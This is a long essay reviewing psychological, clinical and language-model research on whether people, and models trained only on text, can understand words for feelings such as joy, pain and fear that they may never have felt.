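| Language | Variation in concreteness explained by the curve | Curve after allowing for groups |
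|---|---|---|
| German | 27% | inverted U |
| French | 13% | inverted U |
| Polish | 13% | none |
| Dutch | 10% | inverted U |
| Indonesian | 9% | inverted U |
| Spanish | 4% | none |
| Italian | 3% | upright U |
| Croatian | 2% | upright U |
| Cantonese | 0.1% | none |
| Mandarin | 0.1% | inverted U |

This part of the argument is less convincing than the simulation. The program groups words by valence and concreteness, so controlling for the groups may remove much of the relation between the two that Winter wants to examine. He accepts that such groups are bound to explain a lot of the variation, but replies that they still exist and that there is no inverted U within them. That may be true of English, but an inverted U remained in half of the other languages. His analysis gives good reason to doubt that the curve describes abstract words in general, but it cannot rule out that some abstract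 words depend on emotion.

In his last test, Winter replaced concreteness with more direct ratings of how much people experience things through their senses. On all three such measures he used for English words, the inverted U became an upright one, with emotional words now more sensory than neutral ones. This is easy to believe of words like "stench" or "excrement", which arouse disgust and are not at all abstract.

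Winter suspects that concreteness ratings give the opposite answer because of their instructions. For the most widely used English scale, raters read that the meaning of an abstract word "depends on language", so their ratings may partly measure how much people need other words to explain it. The inverted U would then show that words people learn through language tend to be emotional, but not that words they cannot connect with the senses tend to be.

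But two of his three sensory measures come from the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, which count interoception as a sense, as Connell and colleagues do. "Joy" can therefore get a high sensory score because people feel joy in their bodies, so a high score is hardly evidence against grounding "joy" in feeling. It does count against the idea that feeling makes up for a lack of sensory experience, since the emotional words do not lack sensory experience on these measures. This objection applies less to the third measure, a general rating of sensory experience, which gave the same result.

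### Experiments that disagree

Winter complains that supporters of the hypothesis rarely mention experiments with the opposite result. *Differential emotional processing in concrete and abstract words* (Yao, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of these. According to Winter, the researchers controlled for much the same properties as Kousta and colleagues, but found that valence helped people recognize concrete words and not abstract ones.

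Yao and colleagues also measured alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. If people need to understand their emotions in order to process abstract words, the effect of valence on those words should depend on how alexithymic a person is, but it did not. This is evidence against a need for insight into one's feelings. It is weaker evidence against a need to have feelings, because someone who cannot tell whether he is angry or anxious may still feel dreadful.

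Other researchers have also found stronger effects for concrete words. Kanske and Kotz found that valence affected people's speed only when the words were concrete. Künecke and colleagues found that electrical activity in a muscle used for frowning changed with the valence of concrete words but not abstract ones. A slight frown is closer to a real emotional reaction than a fast button press is, so this result is especially hard to reconcile with the general hypothesis. We might also expect this result if a word like "manure" brings an unpleasant thing to mind more vividly than a word like "injustice" does.

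Newcombe and colleagues found that people sorted abstract words into categories faster and more accurately when the words readily evoked emotional experience. In two other studies, however, such effects appeared only when the researchers presented the more emotional words in one block and the less emotional ones in another, which drew attention to the emotion.

Goriachun, Strijkers and colleagues report seven experiments in *The role of social and emotional experience in representing abstract words*. When people sorted words into categories, valence (how positive or negative a word is) helped both English and French speakers with abstract words, but only when the task required them to judge valence. Valence had a stronger effect on a word when people had just seen an emotional one. Goriachun and colleagues conclude that valence plays a "strategic role", meaning that people use it when the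 task makes it relevant.

This would explain why the results conflict. It would also make the experiments less informative about how people use value words in ordinary life. Someone searching a government report for the word "wellbeing" doesn't need to consider how anyone feels. A daughter deciding whether her mother has any wellbeing left in a care home may think for weeks about what her mother's days are like, attending to feeling throughout. If people draw on feeling when it is relevant, the daughter is much more likely to do so than the person searching the report or a student pressing buttons twice a second in an experiment.

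### Emotion learned from other words

If abstract words are more emotional on average, speakers might have learned this from the other words used alongside them, without connecting each word to a feeling. Lenci, Lebani and Passaro (2018) explored this possibility in *The Emotions of Abstract Words*, using 417 Italian nouns that people had rated for abstractness.

The researchers asked 60 Italian speakers to list nouns that they strongly associated with each of eight emotions, such as joy, fear and disgust. They kept the nouns that people had given for only one emotion, then added the names of the emotions and their synonyms, making 163 starting words. A program then counted how often words occurred within a few words of each other in a large collection of newspaper articles and web pages. It used these counts to represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words used in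 similar surroundings had similar vectors. The vector for an emotion was the average of the vectors for its starting words.

The researchers could then calculate how emotional any noun was by adding up its similarity to six of the emotions:

affective score(noun) = cos(noun, joy) + cos(noun, fear) + … + cos(noun, trust)

Here "cos" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum includes both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so a noun scores highly if it appears in the same contexts as words for any of them.

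Abstract nouns had clearly higher emotion scores than concrete ones, and the words around them were more emotional too. Together with the nouns' frequency and the strength of their ties to neighbouring words, these scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in abstractness ratings. Lenci and colleagues suggest that the emotional content of abstract words "might itself be a consequence of their linguistic distribution". For example, "pollution" may get some of its unpleasantness from appearing near words like "danger", "sick" and "harm". Someone who had read about pollution but never seen a dirty river could pick this up.

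The study shows that the information is in the text, so people could learn it from language, but it does not show that they do. The causation could run the other way, from feeling to text, because people who have felt grief write about it alongside other sad words.

The method also needs people at the start. The program uses *gioia*, the Italian word for "joy", as one of its fixed points for measuring other words, much as the dictionary reader needs a few words from outside the dictionary. It doesn't work out what joy is. If all the speakers had listed funerals for joy and birthdays for sadness, the program could still have done its calculations.

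Lenci and colleagues think that some words, possibly including emotion words, rest directly on experience, while many others connect with experience only through those words. They therefore do not claim that every word gets its emotion from text. Their view resembles Harnad's treatment of "zebra". "Joy" would play the role of "horse", and "pollution" or "democracy" would be learned partly from words like "joy".

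### "Joy" compared with most abstract words

Winter concludes that most abstract concepts are not grounded in emotion, and the evidence supports him. But this is little evidence about "joy", which is not a typical abstract word. People say they experience joy mainly inside their bodies, and even if most words get their emotional associations from language, "joy" could be an exception. The affective grounding hypothesis is strongest for "joy" and weaker for words like "democracy".

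"Wellbeing" is harder to classify. "Mood", "vitality" and "serenity" all have strong interoceptive ratings, and someone thinking about a friend's wellbeing may well consider all three. She may also consider whether he has a decent job, and whether he is mistaken about his marriage, as the deluded man was about his life. Her own feelings probably help her more with the first three than with his job or marriage.

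A feeling can accompany a word without being part of its meaning, and this distinction applies even to "joy". The word "dentist" makes many people uneasy, but the unease is only an association, because a girl who enjoys her check-ups still knows what a dentist is. "Joy" is more closely connected to joy, since the word refers to the feeling. But the case of the barwoman suggests that a speaker can refer to a feeling without having had it, and so without partly reliving it.

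Experiments on ordinary adults cannot easily separate these possibilities. Nearly all participants have presumably felt joy, know that it is good, and have read thousands of sentences that put "joy" near other pleasant words, so any of the three could explain a quick response to the word. Researchers would learn more from people who lack one of the three, such as a woman who knows that fear is unpleasant and has read plenty of ghost stories but has never been afraid.

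## Do people who lack a feeling understand the word for it?

Researchers have not found anyone who fits this description exactly, but a few people come close. Some are born unable to feel pain, and a rare disease can destroy the part of the brain that normally sets off fear. These people hear the words "pain" and "fear" used in the same ways as everyone else does. If the meaning of such a word depends on the feeling, they should fail to understand part of it. They provide a stricter test than people with alexithymia, who still have the feelings they struggle to name.

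### Pain

A genetic study, *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. When she broke a bone in her foot at age four, her doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed the foot. By age five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She gets upset when she sees blood, although she does not respond normally to painful events.

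Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well 12 patients with this condition judge the pain of others. The patients had not felt normal pain anywhere in their bodies since birth. According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post that quotes the paper, the patients did not grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them hard, or applied heat of 50 degrees Celsius.

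The patients and a large comparison group rated imaginary events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, from 1 to 10 for how much they would hurt. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the comparison group's, and they were about as likely to see pain in photographs or films of pained faces. They then watched clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder falling on his back and a boxer badly straining his ankle, without seeing the victims' faces or hearing them cry out. The patients gave these clips lower pain ratings than the comparison group did, disagreed more with one another, and found the clips less upsetting.

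In the first two tasks, the patients could rely on what people say about dentists and on how a face in pain looks. They had fewer such clues when judging a silent fall. Someone who has fallen on his back can imagine how the skateboarder feels, but the patients have to infer it. This suggests that feeling pain helps people judge it in cases nobody has described to them.

However, a person can misjudge the skateboarder's pain and still understand the word "pain", just as someone can know what "expensive" means and guess far too low at the price of a racehorse. The good results also call for some caution, because a study with only 12 patients could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups.

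The patients' judgments of pain depended strongly on their emotional empathy, as measured by a questionnaire, but the comparison group's did not. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later brain-scanning study by Danziger's team that may help to explain this. Thirteen patients and 13 healthy people watched videos of injuries and pained faces. In both groups, the videos activated two brain areas that earlier studies had linked to pain. The researchers thought this activity reflected how upsetting the videos were and did not require viewers to re-create the pain. Grief and social exclusion also activate these areas, so the patients may have drawn on kinds of suffering they knew.

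The two groups still seem to have reached their judgments differently. Only the healthy viewers showed more bodily arousal when these areas were more active. Empathy scores correlated with activity in regions that people use to take another person's perspective, but only among the patients. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains also responded less to the pain of others. People who can feel pain may therefore routinely use that ability to judge pain in others, even if the patients can judge it without feeling pain themselves.

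Some patients with congenital insensitivity to pain may know more about pain than the name suggests. Weisman, Quintner and Masharawi, in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: A Misnomer*, object that the name confuses pain with nociception, the nervous system's detection of harm to the body. A person could lack nociception and still have another kind of pain. *Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a patient whose only known pain was a headache, and links the case to the physical hurt some people feel after losing someone they love.

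### Fear

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers tried to frighten a 44-year-old woman known as S.M. A genetic disease had destroyed her amygdalae, two small structures deep in the brain that help trigger fear. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. The researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, where she held a snake for over three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous ones. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark, poked one of the monsters in the head, and rated her fear at zero.

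S.M. also kept an electronic diary for three months, rating how far each of 50 emotion words applied to her at random moments of the day. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to "afraid", "scared", "fearful" and "nervous", and also to "guilty" and "ashamed". She reported the other basic emotions often, and she rated "fearless" highest on average.

After watching clips from horror films, S.M. said that most people would probably find them scary, although she did not. Feinstein and colleagues take this as evidence that she understands the concept of fear. But when the neuroscientist Daniel Tranel asked her what fear is, she answered, "I truly have no clue", according to The Durango Herald's *She lives without fear*. The two remarks are compatible, because S.M. can predict which films will frighten people without knowing what fright feels like, just as the barwoman can tell which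 customers are drunk.

She is less reliable when she applies the word to herself. Her son recalled in National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* that she always used to say she was scared of snakes. When the family came across a large one on the road, she picked it up and put it in the grass. Perhaps she had learned that people say this about snakes, and had no feeling to check it against. Or she may have been repeating something that was true when she was small.

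S.M. remembers being afraid of the dark and of a Doberman that once pinned her in a corner and left her "gut-wrenching scared". This happened before the disease destroyed her amygdalae, so she had probably learned the word "scared" while she could still feel fear. Her case is therefore a less clear test than those of the pain patients, who lacked normal pain from birth.

The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps also doubts that amygdala damage explains S.M.'s fearlessness. Her team has worked with other patients with severely damaged amygdalae, all of whom feel fear in daily life. She suggests that S.M., after so many tests, might be behaving as she thinks the researchers expect. Feinstein thinks this highly unlikely because his team never told S.M. that they were interested in fear. He accepts that injuries elsewhere in her brain may have contributed to her fearlessness.

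### Fear in other people's faces

S.M. cannot recognize fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, though she can draw happy, sad and angry ones. *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) notes that damage to both amygdalae can impair the recognition of fear without impairing the recognition of whose face it is. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people whose amygdalae are damaged later in life recognize frightened faces normally. One explanation is that a child needs working amygdalae to learn how arousing the negative emotions are. This would support affective grounding, since S.M. would lack knowledge that other people get from their own fear.

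Other patients make this explanation less likely. In *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013) tested twins with the same disease and found that they recognized fear in people's voices without difficulty. In one task they were unusually good at telling frightened voices from neutral ones. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognize fear normally.

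S.M. may have trouble recognizing fear because of where she looks. In the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the amygdala helps people attend to the whites of other people's widened eyes. If S.M. does not attend to them, she would miss one of the best signs of fear even with a complete understanding of the word.

### A breath of carbon dioxide

Researchers eventually frightened S.M. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that she and two other women with amygdala damage took a deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which can make people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked and tried to tear off their masks, compared with three of 12 healthy people. The patients had shown no fear beforehand, whereas many of the healthy people had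 begun to sweat. The researchers concluded that the brain can produce fear without the amygdala when the danger comes from inside the body.

Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, reports that S.M. groped for the mask, cried for help, and later described the panic as the "number one, worst" feeling ever. The three women called the feeling panic even though they said it was entirely new to them, and Jarrett asks how they knew what it was.

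The three women may have recognized panic from descriptions they had heard. People say that someone who panics feels her heart pound, thinks she is about to die and desperately wants to get away. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports that all three were afraid of suffocating and dying, so they had good reason to think the description fitted. A teenager similarly recognizes a feeling from a description when she learns the word "Schadenfreude" and realizes that she has felt it, but these women learned the word before they had the feeling. If this is right, "panic" already referred to the right feeling when they used it of other people, even though they could not remember having felt it themselves.

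S.M.'s childhood memories complicate this explanation. She remembered being afraid of a Doberman, so it is odd that the feeling the gas gave her seemed entirely new. Perhaps fear of a dog feels quite unlike fear of suffocating. According to the Durango Herald, she also described the episode as a loss of control and unsteadiness, which is a fairly mild description of terror.

The newspaper also reports that S.M. told Tranel she wondered what it was like "to actually be afraid of something". The interview came out after the carbon dioxide study. If Tranel also recorded it after the study, S.M. had already felt panic and still did not think she knew what fear was. She may have thought that being afraid *of* something, such as a man with a knife, was different from that panic. Having a feeling once may not be enough to learn how widely other people apply the word for it.

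### Emotional and moral words in psychopathy

People with psychopathy typically feel little guilt or concern for others, and many also seem to feel less fear. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares them with people who have amygdala damage and finds that both groups startle less at threats and are worse at recognizing fear in others. If people need such feelings to understand emotional and moral words, psychopathic people should have trouble with a large part of that vocabulary.

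According to *The Differentiation of Narrative Styles in Individuals with High Psychopathic Deviate*, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as having "semantic dementia", meaning that they spoke fluently but their words were empty. Williamson, Harpur and Hare (1991) tested a version of this idea by giving prisoners a lexical decision task like the one Kousta and colleagues used. Non-psychopathic prisoners recognized emotional words faster than neutral ones, as most people do, but psychopathic prisoners showed little of this advantage. Their brains' electrical responses to the two kinds of word also differed less.

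So a word like "murder" may affect psychopathic people less than it affects others, but they may still understand it just as well. Someone who has worked in a mortuary for thirty years might also react calmly to "corpse", and nobody would doubt that he understands it.

Later work makes the result harder to interpret. Most studies of psychopathic language took place in prisons, where people tend to have weaker reading skills. *Clarifying the roles of schizotypy and psychopathic traits in lexical decision performance* (Vanova, Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among 78 healthy adults, those who scored higher on meanness and boldness were worse at telling words from non-words in general. A general weakness would not by itself explain why emotional words gave the psychopathic prisoners so little advantage, but it does make comparisons between groups less certain. Studies of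 how people with antisocial personality disorder talk also disagree: according to *The Emotional Lexicon of Individuals Diagnosed with Antisocial Personality Disorder*, some found their emotional language rich and others found it poor.

Moral words are a separate test. Most children can tell a moral wrong, such as hitting someone, from a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. They think hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, while wearing pyjamas would then be fine. In 1995, James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs too. They may have condemned everything to appear virtuous.

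Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed this temptation by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so a prisoner who called everything a moral wrong would get half the answers wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but some component traits did, as did intelligence. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) pooled a larger body of research and found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgment.

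Psychopathic people can therefore apply "morally wrong" much as others do, at least to familiar cases. Whether they mean the same by it depends partly on what "wrong" means. If Stevenson was right that people use moral words to express approval and disapproval, a prisoner who does not care about hitting could sort it correctly without sincerely calling it wrong. He would be reporting what other people condemn, and a sorting task cannot distinguish that from a sincere moral judgement.

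### Colour words in people born blind

People born blind also learn words for something they have never experienced, in their case colour rather than a feeling. There are many more of them than people like S.M., so researchers have been able to study what they know in more detail.

Blind people know a good deal about how colours are related. *Consensus Paper* reports that many can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and that they know colours form a circle. Saysani and colleagues found this by asking blind and sighted people to judge the similarity of named colours. Blind people also learn what colours suggest to others. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* says they often have consistent associations with colours, which they acquire through language.

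Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) found evidence against the idea that blind children learn all this simply by remembering what sighted people say. They asked 20 people born blind, and two groups of sighted people, to sort or order animals by size, shape, texture and colour. The groups largely agreed about everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so it should have been the easiest to learn from descriptions. The pattern of mistakes suggested that the blind participants often worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived. A blind person might reason, for example, that a bat has fur because it is a mammal.

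This method works well but misses some details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both blind and sighted people thought elephants were larger than bears, but only the sighted thought bears were larger than cows. It also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables. When asked to sort the same foods into groups, however, they did not use colour. Knowing that a lemon is yellow apparently did little to shape how they thought about lemons.

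Blind people also understand why things have the colours they do. In a later study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021), blind and sighted adults both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow, but they understood that its colour depends on the kind of fruit it is, while a car's colour depends on the buyer's taste.

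Blind people can learn an impressive amount about colour, but they still do not know what yellow looks like. Neither does Mary, the scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who has never seen colour. Joy may be harder to learn about in this way. Yellow is not better than blue, so a blind person can learn how colours are related without learning whether any are good or bad. But someone who learned only that joy is close to delight and far from grief would not yet know which of these feelings people want.

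### The feelings that remain

According to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, re-creating sensory experience could be necessary for understanding, contribute to it without being necessary, or do neither. We can ask the same about feeling and the words for it.

The strictest affective account is that nobody can understand "pain" without having felt it. The patients who rated the dentist's drill like everyone else are strong evidence against this, unless most of them have had something like the headache. Their trouble with the silent accidents suggests that feeling helps people apply the word when they have few other clues. Blind people's knowledge of colour is similar. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* observes that blind people talk about colour just like sighted people, but Kim and Connolly found differences when they asked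 about details.

All of these people have other experiences that could help them understand the word. S.M. knows excitement, because she compared the haunted house to a rollercoaster, and she knows disgust and distress. She could combine these into a fair idea of fear as a feeling that is as rousing as a rollercoaster ride but horrible, and that makes people want to run away. Harnad's child learns "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" in a similar way. The pain patients can be sad or lonely, so they know what it is like to feel bad. Even the psychopathic prisoners can presumably enjoy a meal and lose their tempers.

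They also have bodies they need to look after, and families and neighbours who talk to them about what is happening. The British girl learned about injury from adults who could see her bitten fingers, and she could see the blood herself. A person who had never had any feelings might not have wanted anything enough to learn to speak, and researchers have no such person to test.

Someone who can manage without any one feeling might not manage without all of them. For example, the reader of the seven-word dictionary could do without any one of its three feeling words, but not without all three.

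## How much of the feeling behind words can be learned from text?

Researchers have never found a person who lacks every feeling, but they can test a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. No one has shown that such a model feels anything, and it has no body to sense. It learns from what people with feelings have written. If it can rank feelings from pleasant to unpleasant as people do, that ranking must be learnable from their words. Failure would be less conclusive, because the text may lack the information or the model may have missed it.

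### How text carries feeling

Suppose someone counts how often each of four words fills the gap in four common phrases. She might get something like this (the numbers are invented):

| Word | "I wish you ..." | "get over your ..." | "screaming with ..." | "quiet ..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| contentment | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| terror | 0 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| gloom | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

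If she subtracts the second column from the first, she gets 9 for joy, 5 for contentment, −4 for terror and −6 for gloom, so the pleasant feelings score higher than the unpleasant ones. If she subtracts the fourth column from the third, terror and joy score higher than gloom and contentment, which roughly matches their order of arousal. She could do both calculations without knowing what any of the four words means.

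A language model learns by making predictions rather than by keeping a table like this. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have done better. A model predicts better if it treats joy and contentment alike after "I wish you" but separates them after "screaming with". Over billions of predictions, it can learn to distinguish feelings by valence and arousal, although nobody specified either one. Lenci and colleagues' program extracted similar information from Italian text by a much simpler method.

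Longer passages carry more information. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that predicting what a person in a text will do next often requires knowing how she feels. A frustrated customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes choices that a calm one would not.

Blind people learn about colours from how others talk about them. Talk about feelings is more informative, because people wish each other joy, apologize for causing grief and ask doctors how to get rid of gloom. A machine that read all this could learn which feelings people want, even if it had never wanted anything itself.

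### Rating words on request

One way to test whether a model has learned the feeling behind words is to ask it to rate them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with human ratings from two sets of word norms. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, include valence and arousal. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, cover six senses, including interoception, and movements of five parts of the body.

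The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. But when asked how much "you" experience something through the body, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. This made the task similar to that of the pain patients who rated how much a dentist's drill would hurt someone else. A model needs to know about people's feelings to do this well, but it doesn't need to have feelings itself.

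The models agreed closely with people on valence. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. On arousal it was only about 0.65 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, partly because arousal is a vaguer question. The Glasgow Norms and another set of human ratings correlated at more than 0.9 for valence but only about 0.6 for arousal.

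Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less a model resembled a person than two people resembled each other. A negative number means that the model resembled a person more than people resembled each other.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
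| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Legs and feet | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

The models did at least as well as people on valence and arousal, but all except GPT-4 did much worse on the senses and movement. Across all the scales and models, 16 of 28 comparisons outside the senses and movement showed no sign that the model was less like a person than another person would be, compared with only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. PaLM's and Gemini's figures look better for movement than for the senses, probably because people also agree less with one another about movement.

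The negative numbers are weak evidence that the model understands valence better than people do. Any two people disagree because of personal quirks, such as one rater's love of snakes or another's unhappy time at school. A model trained on the writing of millions of people probably has fewer of these quirks, so it can agree with each person better than they agree with each other.

The interoception figures matter most for "joy", because people say they experience joy mainly inside their bodies. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini matched people much more closely on whether a word like "joy" is good than on which words are connected with bodily sensations. GPT-4 came close to people on both. Something besides its training on images probably helped, because photographs do not show hunger or a pounding heart.

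These models date from 2023 or shortly afterwards. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 more recent ones on 751 English nouns. The models rated how strongly they related each noun to 14 things, such as human emotion, morality, colour and their own movement. The best model's ratings, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The main text estimates that the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89, but an appendix puts that figure at about 0.78. If the appendix is right, the best models agreed with people almost as closely as two groups of people would agree with each other.

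The separate scores show which kinds of knowledge depend on the size of the model. In the table, "4B" means the model has four billion adjustable numbers. The feeling and thought column combines the scales for emotion, thought, morality, and how positive or negative a word is.

| Model | Senses | Own movement | Feeling and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
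| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The small Llama model did almost as well as the largest models on feeling and thought, although its sensory ratings had no useful relation to people's. It therefore seems relatively easy to learn from text which words people connect with emotion. The larger models now do well on the senses too, so the sensory weakness that Xu and colleagues found may have been a limitation of the models they tested rather than of text. Movement remains hard for several of the newest models, perhaps because people seldom write about movements that everyone makes.

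Some of the models may have been trained on the norms, which are public. But a model that had memorized whole tables of ratings should also do well on movement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not.

### Listing what comes to mind

A rating task specifies which feature the model should consider. S.M. could say that most people would find a horror film scary, but that does not show she would think of fear if someone mentioned the film. To see which features models mention without being given one, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two experiments in which people had described words freely.

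In one of these, *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* (Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer, 2018), 60 volunteers at Ulm University wrote down about four properties, situations or associations for each abstract German noun they were given, as spontaneously as possible. Ten people described each noun. Coders sorted the answers into categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" counted as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state or emotion, and "sun" as only an association.

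The 21 models described English translations of 293 of these nouns, ten times each. For each noun, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated what share of the answers fell into each of four categories: sensorimotor, social, internal states and emotion, and verbal associations. They reported how often models used each category overall and whether models and people used it for the same words.

A model can match people on one of these measures but not the other. Suppose people's lists are 60 per cent emotional for "grief", 30 per cent for "talent" and 10 per cent for "theory". A model whose lists are 30, 15 and 5 per cent emotional mentions emotion half as often as people do, but its correlation with them is a perfect 1 because its shares rise and fall in proportion to theirs. A model with shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent mentions emotion as often as people do overall, but for the wrong words.

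The models gave fewer properties about emotion and internal states than people did, and more verbal associations. Averaged over the four categories, the best correlation with people was about 0.37, for Llama 3.1 70B, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. On emotion and internal states alone, Llama scored 0.46, but some of the newest models did much worse, with GPT-5.4 at 0.26, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.16.

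Larger models were no better. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came last, behind the 4-billion-parameter version. The models, even those from different companies, also resembled one another more than any of them resembled people.

In the second experiment, a guessing game, the models gave five clues to help a partner identify a word. The researchers compared 236 abstract words, half of which named emotions. The models' best correlation with people was 0.36 in the full table of results (the main text gives 0.33), while the correlation between people was 0.91.

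Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge about feeling but do not use it as people do when describing words freely. The researchers think more text and larger models will probably not close the gap. Similarly, the blind participants who could name the colour of a lemon did not use colour when they sorted fruit.

### Does the gap come from the way models answer?

Models might give short, general answers about grief out of habit, whatever they have learned about it. Similarly, a crossword setter who has lost her husband might respond to the word "grief" with "mourning", "loss", "black" and "Hamlet", because she has spent years collecting words that go with other words. Her list would contain little about what grief feels like.

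The models' task also differed from the volunteers'. The volunteers in Ulm wrote in German, could give three properties or five, and could skip a word if nothing came to mind. The models had to give exactly four properties for every word. The models were shown "sympathy" as an example, with one answer in each category. The volunteers saw other examples, such as "colorful" and "loud" for "hallucination".

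The ceiling of 0.97 may also make the gap look larger than it is. It estimates how well two groups of similar German speakers would agree if their answers were sorted in the same way. English-speaking retired people whose answers were sorted by coders elsewhere would probably agree less with the students. That level of agreement would be a fairer comparison for the models, but nobody seems to have measured it.

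Chlapanis and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. A language model had sorted the models' answers into categories, but the correlations hardly changed when people re-sorted some of the answers. Running one small model 100 times instead of ten raised its average correlation only from 0.31 to 0.32.

The guessing game is evidence that the wording of the first task does not fully explain the gap. The gap remained even though the game's instructions were quite different and told models not to list whatever came to mind. But the researchers tried only one prompt in each experiment. They could ask a model to answer like a student thinking about her own life. If the correlation rose sharply, the gap would be mostly one of style.

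The results for concrete words are also hard to explain by a lack of feeling. In the guessing game, the models' correlations with people were between 0.29 and 0.53 for concrete words, again far below the human ceiling. Models may describe a table differently from people because they have never touched one, or because they give clues in an unusual way, but a lack of joy and grief is an unlikely reason. The same cause may explain much of the difference for abstract words.

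Even people's lists do not show everything a word means to them. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* cautions that such lists reflect regularities in how people describe a concept, and that some parts of its meaning are hard to put into words. A widow may know what grief is like but be unable to describe it in four short answers. So the lists show that models describe abstract words differently from people, but they are weak evidence about whether the models lack part of the meaning.

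### Finding an emotion inside a model

Researchers can look at a model's internal activity to avoid depending on its answers. At each point in a text, this activity is a long list of numbers that the model uses to predict what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models, starting with 171 emotion words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

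They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion. The model then read the stories, and the researchers recorded its activity from the fiftieth token onwards (a token is a word or part of a word), by which time the emotion should be clear. They averaged this activity over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions:

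emotion vector(joy) = average activity in joy stories − average activity in all emotion stories

If the averages had only three numbers each, they might be (5, 2, 7) for joy and (4, 2, 3) for all emotions, and the vector for joy would be (1, 0, 4). The second number becomes zero because it is the same in both averages, perhaps because it reflects storytelling in general. The third number matters most because it is unusually high in stories about joy. The researchers also removed patterns common in the model's activity when it read unemotional text.

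The result is a direction in the model's activity. The joy vector is active at some point in a new text if the model's activity there lies largely in the "joy" direction.

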